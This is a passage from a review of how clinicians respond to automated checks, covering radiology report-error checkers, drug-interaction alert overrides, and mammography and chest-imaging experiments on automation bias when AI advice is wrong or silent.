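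Turning the pop-ups off for a while would help show whether radiologists had learned to avoid the errors or had come to depend on RadCLARE. If they had learned, their drafts should still contain fewer errors than before RadCLARE, at least for a time. If they had become dependent, their drafts should contain more errors than in the baseline year. To keep patients protected during the test, a hospital could delay the pop-ups and have another person deal with the flags. Nobody appears to have tried this with a report checker.

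### Other checkers in daily use

Few results from other deployments have been published, and none appear to show how radiologists' responses changed over time. In a 2025 editorial described in AuntMinnie's *LLMs may boost error detection in x-ray reports*, Cristina Marrocchio and Nicola Sverzellati note that researchers had yet to show whether language models lower the error rate in daily practice or let radiologists spend less time proofreading. They treat shorter proofreading as a possible benefit, but it also raises concerns about complacency. Whether it is a benefit or a problem depends on which errors the checker misses.

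The most detailed figures on what happened after a flag come from *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023), which describes a safety net for urgent CT scans. An AI system looks for serious abnormalities on the images, and language software checks whether the radiologist's report agrees. Of 12,412 scans that the AI marked as positive, the workflow flagged 46 because the report disagreed and the radiologist had not engaged with the AI's result. The AI was right in 26 of the 46 (57%). In 85% of cases, staff documented a correction and told the people affected within 24 hours of signing.

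This is a good response, given that almost half the flags were false. But 46 flags are too few to cause alert fatigue, and a quality assurance process followed them up. A pop-up that radiologists can close on their own may not get the same attention. The workflow can catch errors that a text checker would miss, but only for abnormalities the image AI looks for.

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at University Hospital Bonn of a checker that radiologists had to ask for. For a week in July 2025, 22 radiologists, most of them residents, had access to DeepSeek-R1 and could choose from ten ready-made prompts, including one that corrected a report's language and another that corrected or improved its content. Users rated the quality of the language correction at a median of 8.5 out of 10 and reported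 no critical errors, meaning mistakes that could harm a patient if left uncorrected. Of the 18 who tried the content prompt, one reported a single critical error and another reported several.

Radiologists request each check, so this design avoids unwanted flags, but it doesn't protect a radiologist who is too rushed or too confident to ask. One week of ratings can't show whether radiologists would come to rely on it.

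At the other extreme, 5C Network, a radiology company, advertises a checker that runs continuously while the radiologist writes. One component compares statements across the report and flags contradictions before submission. Radiologists would see flags on unfinished text, so the company could record both the original wording and how they responded to each flag, but it has apparently not published such data.

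Some hospitals may not be free to record how individual radiologists respond to flags. In Bonn, the works council, which represents employees, approved the system on condition that its use stayed voluntary and that the hospital gathered no usage statistics to monitor staff. A log of which radiologists override correct flags could easily breach that condition. Researchers might avoid this by pooling the responses so that nobody can identify an individual, but they then couldn't tell whether everyone had become slightly less attentive or a few people had stopped reading the flags altogether.

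## Drug-interaction alerts: what clinicians do when most alerts are unhelpful

Hospitals have logged doctors' responses to prescribing alerts since at least 2000. When a doctor orders a drug, software compares the order with the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and shows an alert if it finds a possible problem. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Override rates are very high, but in many hospitals most of the overrides were sound decisions, so the rates are weaker evidence of alert fatigue than people often claim.

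### How often doctors override

*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found that doctors overrode 90% of drug-interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). The rate stayed high even at hospitals that had adjusted their software to produce far fewer alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) found a lower average of 80%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. Chance explains almost none of the variation between studies in the 2024 review, so neither average reliably predicts the rate at a particular hospital.

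### Overrides that reviewers agreed with

A doctor can be right to override an alert even when the alert is technically correct. For example, two drugs may interact, but the doctor already knows this and plans to monitor the patient with blood tests. Researchers therefore ask pharmacists or doctors to read the patient's record and judge whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

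Two later studies show that a high override rate doesn't necessarily mean doctors are making mistakes. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, doctors overrode all 37,100 alerts that recommended a different dose because of a patient's kidney function. According to the trade site EHRIntelligence, reviewers considered 90.5% of these overrides appropriate. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where doctors overrode 95%. Reviewers agreed with 79% of a sample of 307 overrides.

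The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney-related doses, outpatients (in Poly and colleagues) | 78% | 29% | 55 |
| Kidney-related doses, Boston inpatients (EHRIntelligence) | 100% | 90.5% | 10 |
| Dose alerts, intensive care (in Poly and colleagues) | 93% | 89% | 10 |
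| All types, Saudi hospitals (Alsaidan and colleagues) | 95% | 79% | 20 |

The outpatient doctors had the lowest override rate but by far the most overrides that were wrong. The Boston doctors were usually right to override, but they also overrode the 12.5% of dose alerts that reviewers considered appropriate.

Whether an override is judged appropriate depends heavily on the criteria. Poly and colleagues list two studies of drug-interaction alerts from the same three years. Doctors overrode about 60% of the alerts in both, but reviewers judged 12% of the overrides appropriate in one study and 68% in the other. Reviewers within a study usually agreed well, so most of the gap probably comes from different rules or different alerts.

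In the Saudi sample, 80% of the alerts followed the software's rules and 79% of the overrides were judged appropriate, so at least 59% of the sampled alerts followed the rules but were still appropriately overridden. For instance, a doctor who makes up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from several tablet strengths can set off several duplicate-drug alerts. Rare types of alert were overrepresented in the sample, and weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the share of overrides judged appropriate to about 87%.

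Wrong overrides sometimes harm patients. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. Most overrides were appropriate, but the researchers identified seven harmful drug reactions, which were more likely when the override was wrong. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no harm among 43 overrides of alerts for drug combinations that patients should never receive. With so few cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 7%.

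It is also unclear how much patients gain when doctors do respond. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined seven randomised trials and one other study, with 43,413 patients. Alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The result was compatible with anything from 44% lower to 34% higher odds of harm.

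### Desensitisation, overload or sensible discounting

Doctors might override a correct alert for several reasons. They may be *desensitised*, meaning that repetition has weakened the alert's effect, even if it is as accurate as ever. They may be *overloaded*, with too much work or information in front of them to pick out the useful alerts. Or they may be *discounting* alerts, reasonably giving them little weight because they have learned that the alerts are usually wrong. A new design might help desensitised doctors, and fewer alerts might help overloaded doctors, but those who discount alerts need more accurate ones.

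Ancker and colleagues tested desensitisation and overload as explanations for alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received 326,203 drug alerts and nearly 1.3 million reminders about matters such as vaccinations. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so that rate could hardly fall further. The reminders gave clearer results because a typical clinician accepted 19% of them.

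Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. If the extra reminders caused the drop, a clinician who went from three per visit to four would accept slightly fewer per visit (0.54 instead of 0.58). Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders.

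These results suggest that the number of alerts matters more than the amount of work. However, the researchers compared different clinicians, not the same clinician under different loads, so differences between their patients could explain the results. Contrary to the overall pattern, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which the researchers suspect was because their patients had complicated conditions.

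Clinicians may override repeated reminders because they have already decided that the patient doesn't need the test and have little reason to reconsider, rather than because of fatigue. When they had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it the first time.

To look for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, and patients seen late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But a typical clinician was already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, and may have become desensitised to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. In an earlier study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to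 35% over 36 weeks.

Experiments give some support to each explanation:

- **Discounting.** In Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's gauge-watching experiment, students complied less with an alarm that was prone to false alarms, although everyone had the same tasks. People may respond to a signal about as often as it has proved right, a habit called *probability matching*.
- **Overload.** In a randomised trial of public health messages, each additional message per week reduced the odds that people remembered the content by 41%. The trial measured memory, not action.
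- **Desensitisation.** Clinicians using a simulated prescribing system under time pressure mishandled eight alerts through automatic actions, without conscious attention. Ancker and colleagues give this as 13% of 211 alerts, but eight of 211 is 4%.

One participant interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* also discounted the hospital's alerts, describing them as ineffective and adding that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

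Comparing override rates across types of alert can help separate fatigue from judgement. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) reason in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that fatigued doctors would override every type at a similar rate. The Saudi doctors overrode 97% of drug-interaction alerts but only 49% of alerts about newly recorded allergies and 12% of stop orders, so they were still telling alerts apart. But they weren't necessarily choosing well, since reviewers disagreed with 21 of 37 sampled overrides of the new-allergy alerts.

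The evidence fits discounting and the number of alerts better than gradual desensitisation, but it can't separate the first two well because systems that produce many alerts usually produce many useless ones. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts and could not check which were useful, so they used repetition as a rough measure of usefulness.

### Showing fewer alerts

Removing alerts that clinicians ignore lowers the override rate even if nobody's behaviour changes. Ancker and colleagues describe a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose the pharmacists had been overriding 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without changing how they respond to any alert.

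The same problem affects *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), a before-and-after study at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore. The hospital stopped showing alerts for intermediate-severity interactions but kept those for severe ones. The researchers focused on orders that had triggered a single alert, because a doctor's response to several at once is hard to interpret.

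| Type of alert | Accepted in the 5 months before | Accepted in the 5 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but the researchers could not separate severe alerts from intermediate ones in the earlier period. The figures would look the same if doctors had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and only 1.5% of intermediate ones. The duplicate and allergy alerts are a better test because the hospital had not changed the rules for them. If the interaction alerts had been using up doctors' attention, acceptance of the other two types should have risen, but it stayed level for duplicates and fell for allergies.

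A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units had a more encouraging result. The units switched, in random order, to software that raised alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German review, reports that the trial included 9,887 patients and that the number of high-risk combinations they received fell by 12% to 14%. Staff also properly monitored more of the combinations that patients still received. The researchers counted drugs given to patients, so removing useless alerts could not automatically improve the result. But only five of the units had interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the benefit may have come from introducing alerts in the other four.

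### Severity tiers and required reasons

Another approach is to make serious alerts harder to dismiss. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service, only one of which displayed alerts differently according to severity. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with 29% at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other.

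Compliance with the most severe alerts was 100% at the tiered hospital, against 34% at the other, but only because the software there blocked the order. These *hard stops* made up only 0.2% of alerts, according to Patient Safety Solutions, so they contributed almost nothing to the overall difference. Doctors could override the moderately severe alerts, but still complied with 29% of them at the tiered hospital, against 10% at the other. That suggests tiering helps, though other differences between the hospitals could have contributed. The compliance rates also include every accepted alert, whether or not the patient needed the change.

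Asking doctors to justify each override seems to achieve little. The Saudi software required a reason, but doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" from the menu for 38% of overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43%. They typed their own explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC". The menus are part of the problem. Wright, McEvoy and Aaron (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, counted 177 different reasons in the menus at ten American sites, with between 3 and 100 at each site. Many sites offered reasons that had nothing to do with interactions. Neither study measured whether requiring a reason made doctors more likely to act on a correct alert.

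A second person can also review the overrides. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a teaching hospital where doctors overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions. Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79% of those recommendations. Doctors evidently would change a prescription on the advice of someone who had already discarded the useless warnings. These results are also some of the clearest support for discounting.

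### How far this carries over to radiology

A doctor responding to a drug alert may have to weigh a small risk against a treatment the patient needs. A radiologist usually only has to decide whether the flagged wording is what they intended. This often takes seconds, although if the report conflicts on left and right, they have to check the images again. Correcting a word is much easier than changing a treatment, so radiologists have less reason to override a correct flag.

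Report checkers also raise fewer warnings than drug-alert systems. The Saudi hospitals' inpatient doctors received 323 alerts per 100 drug orders, while the three-step o3 design would raise about nine flags per 100 reports. The notifications that Minn, Zandieh and Filice studied were even rarer, and radiologists corrected most of the real errors. An override rate of 80% or 90% for drug alerts is therefore a poor predictor of how radiologists will respond to report checkers, and is probably too pessimistic for correct flags. Radiologists might respond much more like prescribers if a checker raised several false flags on every report.

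Repeated unhelpful alerts could be a problem in both settings. A radiologist who often writes that a liver is "normal in size and shape" before describing cysts might get the same false flag week after week. At the teaching hospital where pharmacists reviewed overrides, one combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused half of the very severe alerts. If a few phrases cause a similar share of a checker's false flags, correcting how the checker handles those phrases could remove many of them. Hiding every flag that a radiologist has dismissed before would be riskier, because the same phrase may be wrong for another patient.

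Tiering needs some adaptation for radiology reports, because drug alerts are usually tiered by how much harm an interaction could cause, whereas Wang and colleagues proposed interrupting radiologists for errors the software is confident about. A wrong-side error meets both criteria, but an omitted cancer may be serious and hard for software to judge. Hard stops are difficult to justify unless false flags are extremely rare, because each one would force a radiologist to reword a correct report before signing it.

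Radiologists also send alerts, to warn referring doctors about urgent findings. In *The rules of actionable reporting*, McCoubrie (2026) calls the overuse of these alerts "The Radiologist Who Cried Wolf" problem. In one study McCoubrie cites, 46% of emergency reports would have needed an alert under American guidance. McCoubrie also warns that referring doctors may stop reading reports that arrive without an alert. Radiologists could likewise stop reading drafts that a checker doesn't flag.

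### Which override rate would be informative

The three-step o3 design has a PPV of 16%, so a radiologist with perfect judgement would override 84% of its flags. A radiologist who hardly reads the flags might override just as many. The hypothetical radiologists below all have that override rate.

| Response to 100 flags, 16 of them correct | Correct flags acted on | False flags acted on | Override rate |
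|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every flag correctly | 16 | 0 | 84% |
| Makes some mistakes | 12 | 4 | 84% |
| Picks 16 flags at random | about 3 | about 13 | 84% |

The radiologist in the bottom row acts on flags at a rate that matches the checker's accuracy, without reading them. This leaves 13 real errors in the reports and may add new ones if acting on a false flag means changing correct text.

The overall override rate is more informative when it differs from the share of flags that are false. If 90% of flags are correct, as in Kunming, and radiologists override 40% of all flags, they must be overriding at least 30 correct flags per 100 flags shown. If only 16% are correct and radiologists override 60%, they must be acting on at least 24 false flags per 100. The real numbers could be much higher.

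A department should therefore report separately how often radiologists override correct flags and how often they override false ones. A high rate for correct flags means that errors are getting through, while a low rate for false flags may be a sign of automation bias. Whoever decides which flags were correct should not know how the radiologist responded, since that could influence the decision.

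Even a high override rate for correct flags doesn't show that radiologists have alert fatigue, because they may have distrusted the checker from the start. Ray and colleagues found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined how to measure alert fatigue, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. They propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes.

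A radiology department could do this with about 60 correct flags from each period, which would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 70% in the share that radiologists act on. At o3's rate of 14 correct flags per 1,000 reports, one radiologist who signs 100 reports a day would collect 60 in about two months, and a group of ten would collect them in about a week. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take about 200 correct flags from each period.

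## Mammography experiments: how radiologists respond when the AI is wrong or silent

Logs of drug alerts record what doctors do when an alert appears, but not what they do when the software misses a problem. Breast imaging experiments have tested both. AI for mammography marks areas of the image that may be cancer, so researchers can compare how the same radiologists read the same images with and without the marks. In the most relevant recent study, radiologists missed many more cancers when the AI had failed to mark them, while false marks did little harm. In other experiments, false alarms also misled radiologists, especially inexperienced ones.

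### Ten readers, 60 mammograms and an eye tracker

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme while they read 60 cases. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, first read the cases without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with Lunit, a commercial AI system that scores suspicious areas from 0 to 100 and marks those that score 10 or more.

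The researchers knew from pathology results or three years of follow-up which women had cancer, and they deliberately included many cases that Lunit had actually got wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something suspicious in another 14 where there was no cancer. Of the remaining 32 cases, 26 were cancers it had marked and six were normal mammograms it had correctly left unmarked.

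Without AI, the median reader found ten (71%) of the 14 cancers that Lunit had missed. With AI, the median reader found between five and six (39%). On the normal mammograms that Lunit had wrongly marked, however, the median reader did better with AI, correctly clearing 39% with the false marks on the screen, compared with 21% unaided.

False marks may, surprisingly, make readers less likely to call a healthy woman back for tests. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three false marks, scoring two at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it without AI, but only two did with AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

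Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In one, AI changes how much suspicion a radiologist needs before acting, so missed cancers and false alarms move in opposite directions. In the other, radiologists follow wrong advice of any kind and make more of both errors. Taib and colleagues' results look like the first kind.

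Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found the same pattern when three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer, using Lunit's software. With AI, the share of cancers they found fell from 81% to 75%, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it, and found 16 they had missed without it.

In both studies, all the readers worked without AI first. They might have called back fewer women the second time even without AI, perhaps because they were more used to the test. A second group that started with AI would have helped rule this out.

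### What the eye tracker adds

A radiologist can miss a cancer by never looking at it, or by looking at it and deciding that it is harmless. Accuracy figures can't distinguish between the two, which is why researchers track gaze. In the cases where Lunit had missed the cancer, readers' eyes paused 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without. In the cases with false marks, each pause lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. (AuntMinnie attributes the second result to the missed cancers, but the researchers' own abstract gives it for the false marks.)

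According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues interpret the first result as reduced search effort and the second as a quicker, more superficial review of the false marks. They also report that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This is puzzling because readers could not know which unmarked cases contained a cancer. If the absence of marks made them search less, they should have searched less on normal cases too. However, there were only six normal cases, probably too few to show this effect.

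The changes in gaze were also small. Pauses became about 6% less frequent, while the share of cancers found fell by almost half. Much of this drop may therefore have come from how readers judged what they saw rather than where they looked. Gaze measures averaged over a whole case can't confirm this, because they don't show whether a reader looked at the cancer.

In an earlier eye-tracking study, 12 radiologists read 150 screening mammograms with and without a different AI system, Transpara. According to Hall (2025), their overall accuracy improved slightly with AI, and the share of cancers they found did not fall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that the radiologists spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast when using AI, and describes this as a more efficient search. That holds as long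 as the AI marks the right areas. A cancer elsewhere in the breast would get less attention, so the same habit could improve results overall but worsen them on the cancers that the AI misses.

### Wrong categories, and how far experience helps

An earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested wrong advice rather than missing marks. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

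| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong advice. Nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, so part of each gap exists because correct suggestions helped the radiologists. A rating also counted as wrong if it was one category off, a much smaller mistake than missing a cancer.

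Later work confirmed that wrong suggestions influence radiologists, but found a smaller effect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own, they followed the wrong ones 36% of the time. When they rated the mammogram first, they changed a correct rating to match the AI's wrong one in 34% of cases.

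The second figure is more relevant to report checking, because a radiologist has always written something before a checker flags it. Committing to an answer first evidently gave little protection, so it is surprising that Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends forming a reading before looking at the AI's output as the easiest protection available.

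Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI cut both rates to about 17% or 18%. However, the heatmap session always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same mammograms for the third time. The adjusted analysis also showed a smaller reduction in the odds of automation bias (44%) than the raw counts imply (62%).

False alarms did more harm in a chest X-ray experiment than in Taib and colleagues' study. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) analysed how five radiologists read 90 X-rays, first without AI and then in three sessions with fake AI results. In the session with the largest effects, wrongly labelling a cancer case "Normal" raised the share of cancers that radiologists missed from 2.7% to 33%. Wrongly labelling a healthy patient's X-ray "Abnormal" raised unnecessary recommendations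 for a CT scan from 51% to 86%. The fake system labelled X-rays "Normal" or "Abnormal", while Lunit's scores showed how suspicious each area was, which might explain why false alarms misled one group and not the other.

Bernstein and colleagues also told the radiologists whether the AI's results would stay in the patient's file. Radiologists accepted 86% of false alarms when they believed the results would stay and 80.5% when they believed the results would be deleted. A checker that logs its warnings, like RadPair's, could have a similar effect.

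In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, very experienced readers rated scans with a false AI mark as normal in 19 of 30 readings, the same number as without AI. For inexperienced readers, the number fell from 19 to 7, and for moderately experienced readers from 18 to 14.

Experience may therefore protect radiologists better when the AI marks something falsely than when it fails to mark a cancer. Taib and colleagues' readers were highly experienced and resisted the false marks, but they overlooked many cancers that the AI had missed. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study fit this pattern less well because wrong suggestions did mislead them, but the study included only five such radiologists.

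### When the AI gives a reason

Mammography marks come with at most a score, but a checker built on a language model can explain each flag in a sentence or two. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a Seoul National University Hospital study of how such explanations affect diagnosis. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from one of two OpenAI models. GPT-5 was right 76% of the time using radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o was right only 27% of the time using the images themselves.

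Readers were more likely to handle the advice well when the model was confident (odds ratio 3.82) and when they had more expertise (odds ratio 2.06). The model's confidence had less effect on experts. Following a confident model helps only if its confident answers are more often right, and in this study high confidence was associated with correct decisions.

Better explanations made readers more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. They lowered the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion by 21% but raised the odds of accepting an incorrect one by 71%. In one case, the model misidentified the type of a chest wall tumour but gave a well-argued explanation, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another, three of five readers were wrong at first, but all five correctly diagnosed a fungal infection after reading the model's explanation. Greater expertise lowered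 the odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion by 46%, and readers' confidence in their own judgement lowered them by 20%.

Whether persuasive explanations would help a report checker depends on what share of its flags are correct. Suppose a radiologist accepts 20% of false flags and dismisses 20% of correct ones, and better explanations change those odds as much as they did in Seoul. For every 100 flags at o3's PPV of 16%, the radiologist would accept about eight more false flags and less than one more correct flag. At Qwen3's PPV of 90%, they would accept about one more false flag and three more correct ones. Better explanations could therefore make an imprecise checker more harmful.

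The form of the explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. The radiologists were randomly assigned to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The ranges in the table depend on whether the model's explanation was correct.

| GPT-4's output | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when it was wrong |
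|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12 percentage points ahead of those who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. It clearly helped more than the list of five diagnoses did, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with hardly any explanation. In cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage.

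Explanations also did little to help clinicians using a deliberately biased imaging AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% with explanations added, a difference that could be due to chance.

A flag on a report is usually easier to check than a diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that AI helps most when clinicians can easily verify its output, although no trial has tested this directly. If a report names different sides in two passages, the checker can quote both, and the radiologist can see the conflict without relying on the checker's explanation. For a possible omission, there may be nothing to quote except the finding itself, so the checker has to explain why it belongs in the impression. A well-written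 explanation is more likely to mislead in such cases, and a trainee may be less able to resist it.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar result from a small simulation in which 20 residents at two levels of training assessed breast imaging cases described in text. The odds of automation bias were about 90% lower at the more advanced level. However, training in how AI works may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received correct advice.

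### Far more errors than in practice

The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases in Taib and colleagues' experiment, and in 30% of the test cases in the experiments by Dratsch and colleagues and by Pesapane. Real systems make far fewer mistakes, so Sánchez treats the experiments as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, not as estimates of how much harm such advice causes in routine screening.

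The difference is greatest for cases the AI clears. In Taib and colleagues' test set, 14 of the 20 cases Lunit had judged negative contained cancer. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports on a study of ordinary screening in which 99.8% of the examinations an AI system cleared were free of cancer for the next year, leaving about two in every 1,000 that were not. If radiologists' chance of catching those two cancers fell by 32 percentage points, as in Taib and colleagues' study, they would miss about 0.6 more cancers per 1,000 examinations the AI had cleared.

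The largest trial suggests that that loss is outweighed by cancers that radiologists find only because the AI marked them. According to Sánchez, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, some of which radiologists had presumably missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76). The trial measured only the net effect, so radiologists using AI may still have overlooked more of the cancers that it failed to mark.

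A lower error rate could also make radiologists trust the AI more. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study had little experience with AI, and radiologists who see it perform well every day might respond differently. In an editorial quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser warns that radiologists who are used to good performance may not notice when a software update makes the AI worse. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on its own cases. The same advice would suit report checkers, which hospitals and companies also update.

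### From searching images to rereading one's own report

None of these experiments involved proofreading. The readers were searching images for an abnormality that might not be there, while a radiologist checking their own report already knows what it was meant to say. That knowledge should make false alarms easier to dismiss, but it may also make errors in the text harder to see, because authors tend to read what they intended to write.

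The two ways of missing a cancer probably carry over to proofreading reports to different extents. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, radiologists changed 168 readings from suspicious to normal when they had the AI's results, and only six the other way. They had rated 161 of the 168 as 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, so they deferred to the AI mostly when they were unsure. (Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since the two sessions were six weeks apart.) A radiologist who notices that a report says "right" where the images show "left" is sure of the mistake, and would be unlikely to leave it because the checker had not flagged it. The danger is that the radiologist reads too quickly to notice such slips.

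Judgements about content leave more room for doubt. A radiologist who wonders whether a small nodule belongs in the impression might leave it out because the checker did not flag it, just as readers dropped faint findings that the AI had not marked. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when residents changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A checker that flags nothing could likewise make a radiologist more confident in a report without prompting them to reread it.

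Radiologists would have many opportunities to rely on a checker in this way. Qwen3, for example, raised no flag on about 95% of the reports in Kunming. Timing also matters. When a program flags errors during dictation, as PowerScribe One does, the radiologist can see that a line has no flag while rereading it, much like reading a mammogram with the marks on the screen. RadCLARE's pop-ups appear after submission, so they can't reassure the radiologist during self-editing.

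Signed reports could improve even if self-editing fell as much as it did in Taib and colleagues' study. Suppose 500 of 10,000 drafts contain an error and radiologists normally catch 71% of the errors themselves. Without a checker, 145 erroneous reports would remain. If a checker caught 80% of the errors, and radiologists corrected all of those but caught only 39% of the rest, 61 would remain. Reports would become worse only if the checker caught fewer than about 52% of the errors. A text-only checker could do that badly in a department where many errors cannot be detected from the text alone.

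## Spelling checkers, AI drafts and colonoscopy: do people check less when a machine checks too?

In a 2024 editorial, Howard Forman, a professor of radiology at Yale, asked whether radiologists would proofread as carefully once a language model had read their reports. The editorial was about a study in which Gertz and colleagues inserted errors into 100 of 200 reports and tested GPT-4 on all 200. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?* quotes the worry that a radiologist might take comfort in the software's work and "do a more cursory review", which could make reports worse even if the checker worked well.

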